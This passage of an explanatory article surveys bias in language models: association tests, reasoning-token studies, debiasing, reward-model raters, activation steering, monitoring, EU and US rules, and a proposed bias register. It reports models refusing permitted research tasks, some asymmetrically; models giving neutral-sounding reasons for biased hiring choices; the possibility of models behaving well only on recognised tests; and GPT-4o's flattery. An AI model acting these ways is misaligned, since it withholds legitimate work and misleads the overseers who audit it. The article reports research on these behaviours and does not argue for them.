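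| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. The Claude result is stronger evidence because both conditions used the same model.

Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for instance, often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, some models have learned to detect social stereotypes while reasoning and correct their answers. This protection takes extra computing time, and a company that turns reasoning off to save money would lose it.

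The most recent test covers GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and raises doubts about what the scores mean. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch street language that developed among young people in cities with many migrants. Models assigned its words and their standard Dutch equivalents to names typical of people with or without a migration background. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 0.80, while the smaller Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

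Dutch participants made the same association, which has a factual basis because many of the words come from migrants' languages. A high score may therefore reflect knowledge of the street language. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 also made the association in their explicit ratings, so the association was not hidden. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the test may be better described as indirect than as implicit, because choosing a name for each word does not require an automatic reaction.

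#### The length of a model's reasoning

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens that models generate while reasoning, seeking a closer equivalent of the reaction times in the human test. They gave models a rule that either followed a stereotype (men with career, women with family) or reversed it, then had them use the rule to categorize a name such as "Steve".

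OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more tokens in most of the ten tests. Extra reasoning isn't unfair if the answer is still correct. The models could just be double-checking an unusual instruction, since they also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender. It used about 67 more tokens when told to follow the stereotype about careers than when told to reverse it. On flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people, it showed the same pattern as the other models.

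Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely reason. Claude discussed whether the task was relevant to bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. But Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test more often when the rule reversed the association, which was not where it usually reasoned longest on race and gender. Lee and Lai therefore leave the cause open.

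Claude refused 21% of the tasks and o3-mini refused 6%, and nearly all the refused tasks were about race. Most of Claude's refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype, while 85% of o3-mini's came when the rule reversed it. So o3-mini refused more often when asked to pair African American names with pleasant words and European American names with unpleasant ones than when asked to do the opposite. A safeguard like this can reinforce the prejudice it was meant to prevent. These models all date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

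Post-training could also teach models how to reason about people, rather than just which answers to avoid. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) adapts five techniques that psychologists have used to reduce stereotyping in people. One has the model focus on the individual instead of the group, gather details about that person and then adjust its first judgement. This is consistent with the hiring game, where relevant personal details reduced stereotyping. The technique can only help where such details are available, and gathering them may mean asking applicants for more private information.

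### Public input

All of these methods require someone to decide which answers are better. If the raters come from one narrow group, a model can learn their prejudices during the stage meant to remove bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often preferred other texts to those in African American English.

Hiring a broader pool of raters is the simplest response. Suppose that 80% of the original raters prefer answer A to answer B, but only 60% of a more varied pool do. A standard reward model gives the answers scores a and b that satisfy

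P(A preferred) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The difference between the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.41, but A's remains higher, so training still pushes the model towards A, though less strongly. A broader pool changes which answer scores higher only if it changes the majority's preference.

A second approach lets the public write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model to judge its own answers by the resulting list. Unlike raters who only click on the better answer, participants can see the rules and argue about them. But people agree most easily on vague statements, and the organisers still choose who takes part and how to use the statements in training.

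A third approach, described in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), learns a few value systems instead of one from people's choices and assigns each person to the system that fits best. It assumes that people mean the same thing by a value such as speed or cheapness but may differ in how much they care about it. Here is an invented example with two train journeys.

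| | Speed | Cheapness | Group 1 (80% speed, 20% cheapness) | Group 2 (20% speed, 80% cheapness) | Average weights (50% each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Express | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Slow train | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Group 1 clearly prefers the express train and Group 2 the slow one. A model trained on the average would treat the two journeys as equally good, even though neither group sees them that way.

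The method has to balance two goals. "Representativeness" measures how well each person's assigned system predicts that person's choices, and "conciseness" measures how much the systems differ from one another. Giving everyone a separate system would represent people best, but many of the systems would be nearly identical.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on real travel choices, where people can easily agree on what the values mean. Agreement is much harder for values like fairness, because people who disagree about affirmative action often disagree about what fairness is. The developer also chooses the list of values, the sample of people and the number of groups. Public input can therefore correct a developer's guesses about what people want, but the developer still decides whatever the public was not asked about.

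### Controls after release

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it. The simplest alternative is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple hiring tests but failed in more realistic ones. When the tests included details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet selected candidates from some groups for interviews up to 12 percentage points more often than others with the same résumé.

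The bias always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This is the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect. This may be because post-training overcorrects for obvious signs of race, such as names, but leaves prejudice against less obvious signs untouched. But Karvonen and Marks also found bias when the only clue was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, so a model can respond to indirect signs too.

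Their own remedy changes the model's internal state while the model runs. They first find the direction in which the model's internal numbers differ, on average, between white and Black candidates. If the averages along this direction are 3 and −1, the software sets every candidate's value to the midpoint, 1, and leaves the rest of the internal state unchanged. The same procedure works for gender.

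This method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the open models, but by 1 to 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models. A cruder version that deleted the direction left some models unable to give valid answers. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't have.

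Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by hiding race from the model, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by making race more visible. The opposite approaches probably worked because the tasks differed. In Sun and colleagues' word test, the model had not detected that race was involved, so a reminder could activate its safeguards. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, race was already influencing the decision, so removing it helped. A company would need to know which problem it has before choosing a method. Removing race also has a drawback, because a model that cannot represent race would be useless for detecting racist abuse.

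#### Monitoring and live learning

Companies can also monitor a system's decisions after release by comparing the results for different groups. Reading the model's explanations is not enough, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 20% and 18%, an auditor needs about 6,000 applicants from each group. Most employers will never have that many, so the company that supplies the system has to do the monitoring. Monitoring also requires data on applicants' race or gender, which many people would rather not provide.

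A system that learns from its users needs further limits. Tay failed within a day, which is a reason to collect new data in batches and check it before training. GPT-4o's flattery is a reason to limit the weight of user ratings and keep the previous version ready to restore. Developers can also limit how much of a model's own output goes into its training data. In the feedback loop calculated earlier, cutting that share from half to a tenth would lower the eventual link between the job and men from 75% to about 61%.

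All these limits slow learning. A system that waits months for approved data is better protected from a sudden campaign by hostile users, but it also keeps outdated attitudes for longer, which increases value lock.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both kinds of problem for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It also allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

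The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for those uses, to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply. The two articles also don't cover every chatbot. A general-purpose model that only answers questions about different countries could repeat the Mississippi stereotype without falling into a high-risk category.

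In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a partisan ideology. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing material such as their system prompts and evaluations.

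The order mainly targets slants that developers introduce deliberately, but most biases in collective social data are unintended. A developer could leave a stereotype alone and claim not to have imposed any ideology, but might have to defend correcting it. Neutrality is also hard to test, because what a model treats as politically neutral changes with the language of the prompt. Still, disclosing system prompts could help outsiders find causes of bias like the three lines in Grok's instructions.

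### A public register of biases

Marin-Llobet and colleagues want a public register that records each model's biases and whether they grow or shrink in later versions. Independent auditors would use a shared set of tests for both open and hidden bias. The tests would also cover less familiar prejudices, such as judging people's character by their faces.

The register would have legal consequences, which the proposal borrows from other industries:

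- Standards would tighten gradually, as they do for the energy use of refrigerators, so that no new model could be more biased than the last.
- Regulators could keep a very biased model out of high-stakes uses, much as they restrict a drug with side effects.
- Developers would pay a tax that depended on how biased a model was and how widely people used it.
- Developers would share liability with the companies that use their models, and would bear more of it if they had concealed a bias.

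The main difficulty is measuring bias, and some researchers who use association tests also criticise them. Oldenhof and colleagues question whether the leading test captures implicit attitudes at all. Bai and colleagues, who invented that test, recommend it as a first indicator of a problem. They don't necessarily want models to score zero, since a model with no such associations might fail to recognise a stereotype.

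A tax would also need a single score for each model, but Claude Opus 4.1's score depended heavily on whether it reasoned first. The setting of a question can affect the score too. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that all the models it tested, including Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, stereotyped more when the prompt placed a scene in 1990. An average could hide real harm, because a strong bias against one group and an equally strong bias in favour of another would cancel out.

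Developers would also have a financial reason to train for the tests. In Lee and Lai's experiment, the Implicit Association Test already appeared by name 1,672 times in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, so a model could learn to behave well on tests that it recognises. Auditors could keep some tests secret and replace them often, but that would make it harder to compare models over time, as the register is meant to do.

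Steven Lehr, one of the proposal's three authors, owns shares in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models, as their paper discloses. Companies like Cangrade could gain business from such rules, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong. A register without the tax would avoid some of these problems, since a disputed score does less damage when no money depends on it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues reject that option because they think a register without consequences would be "a mere academic exercise".
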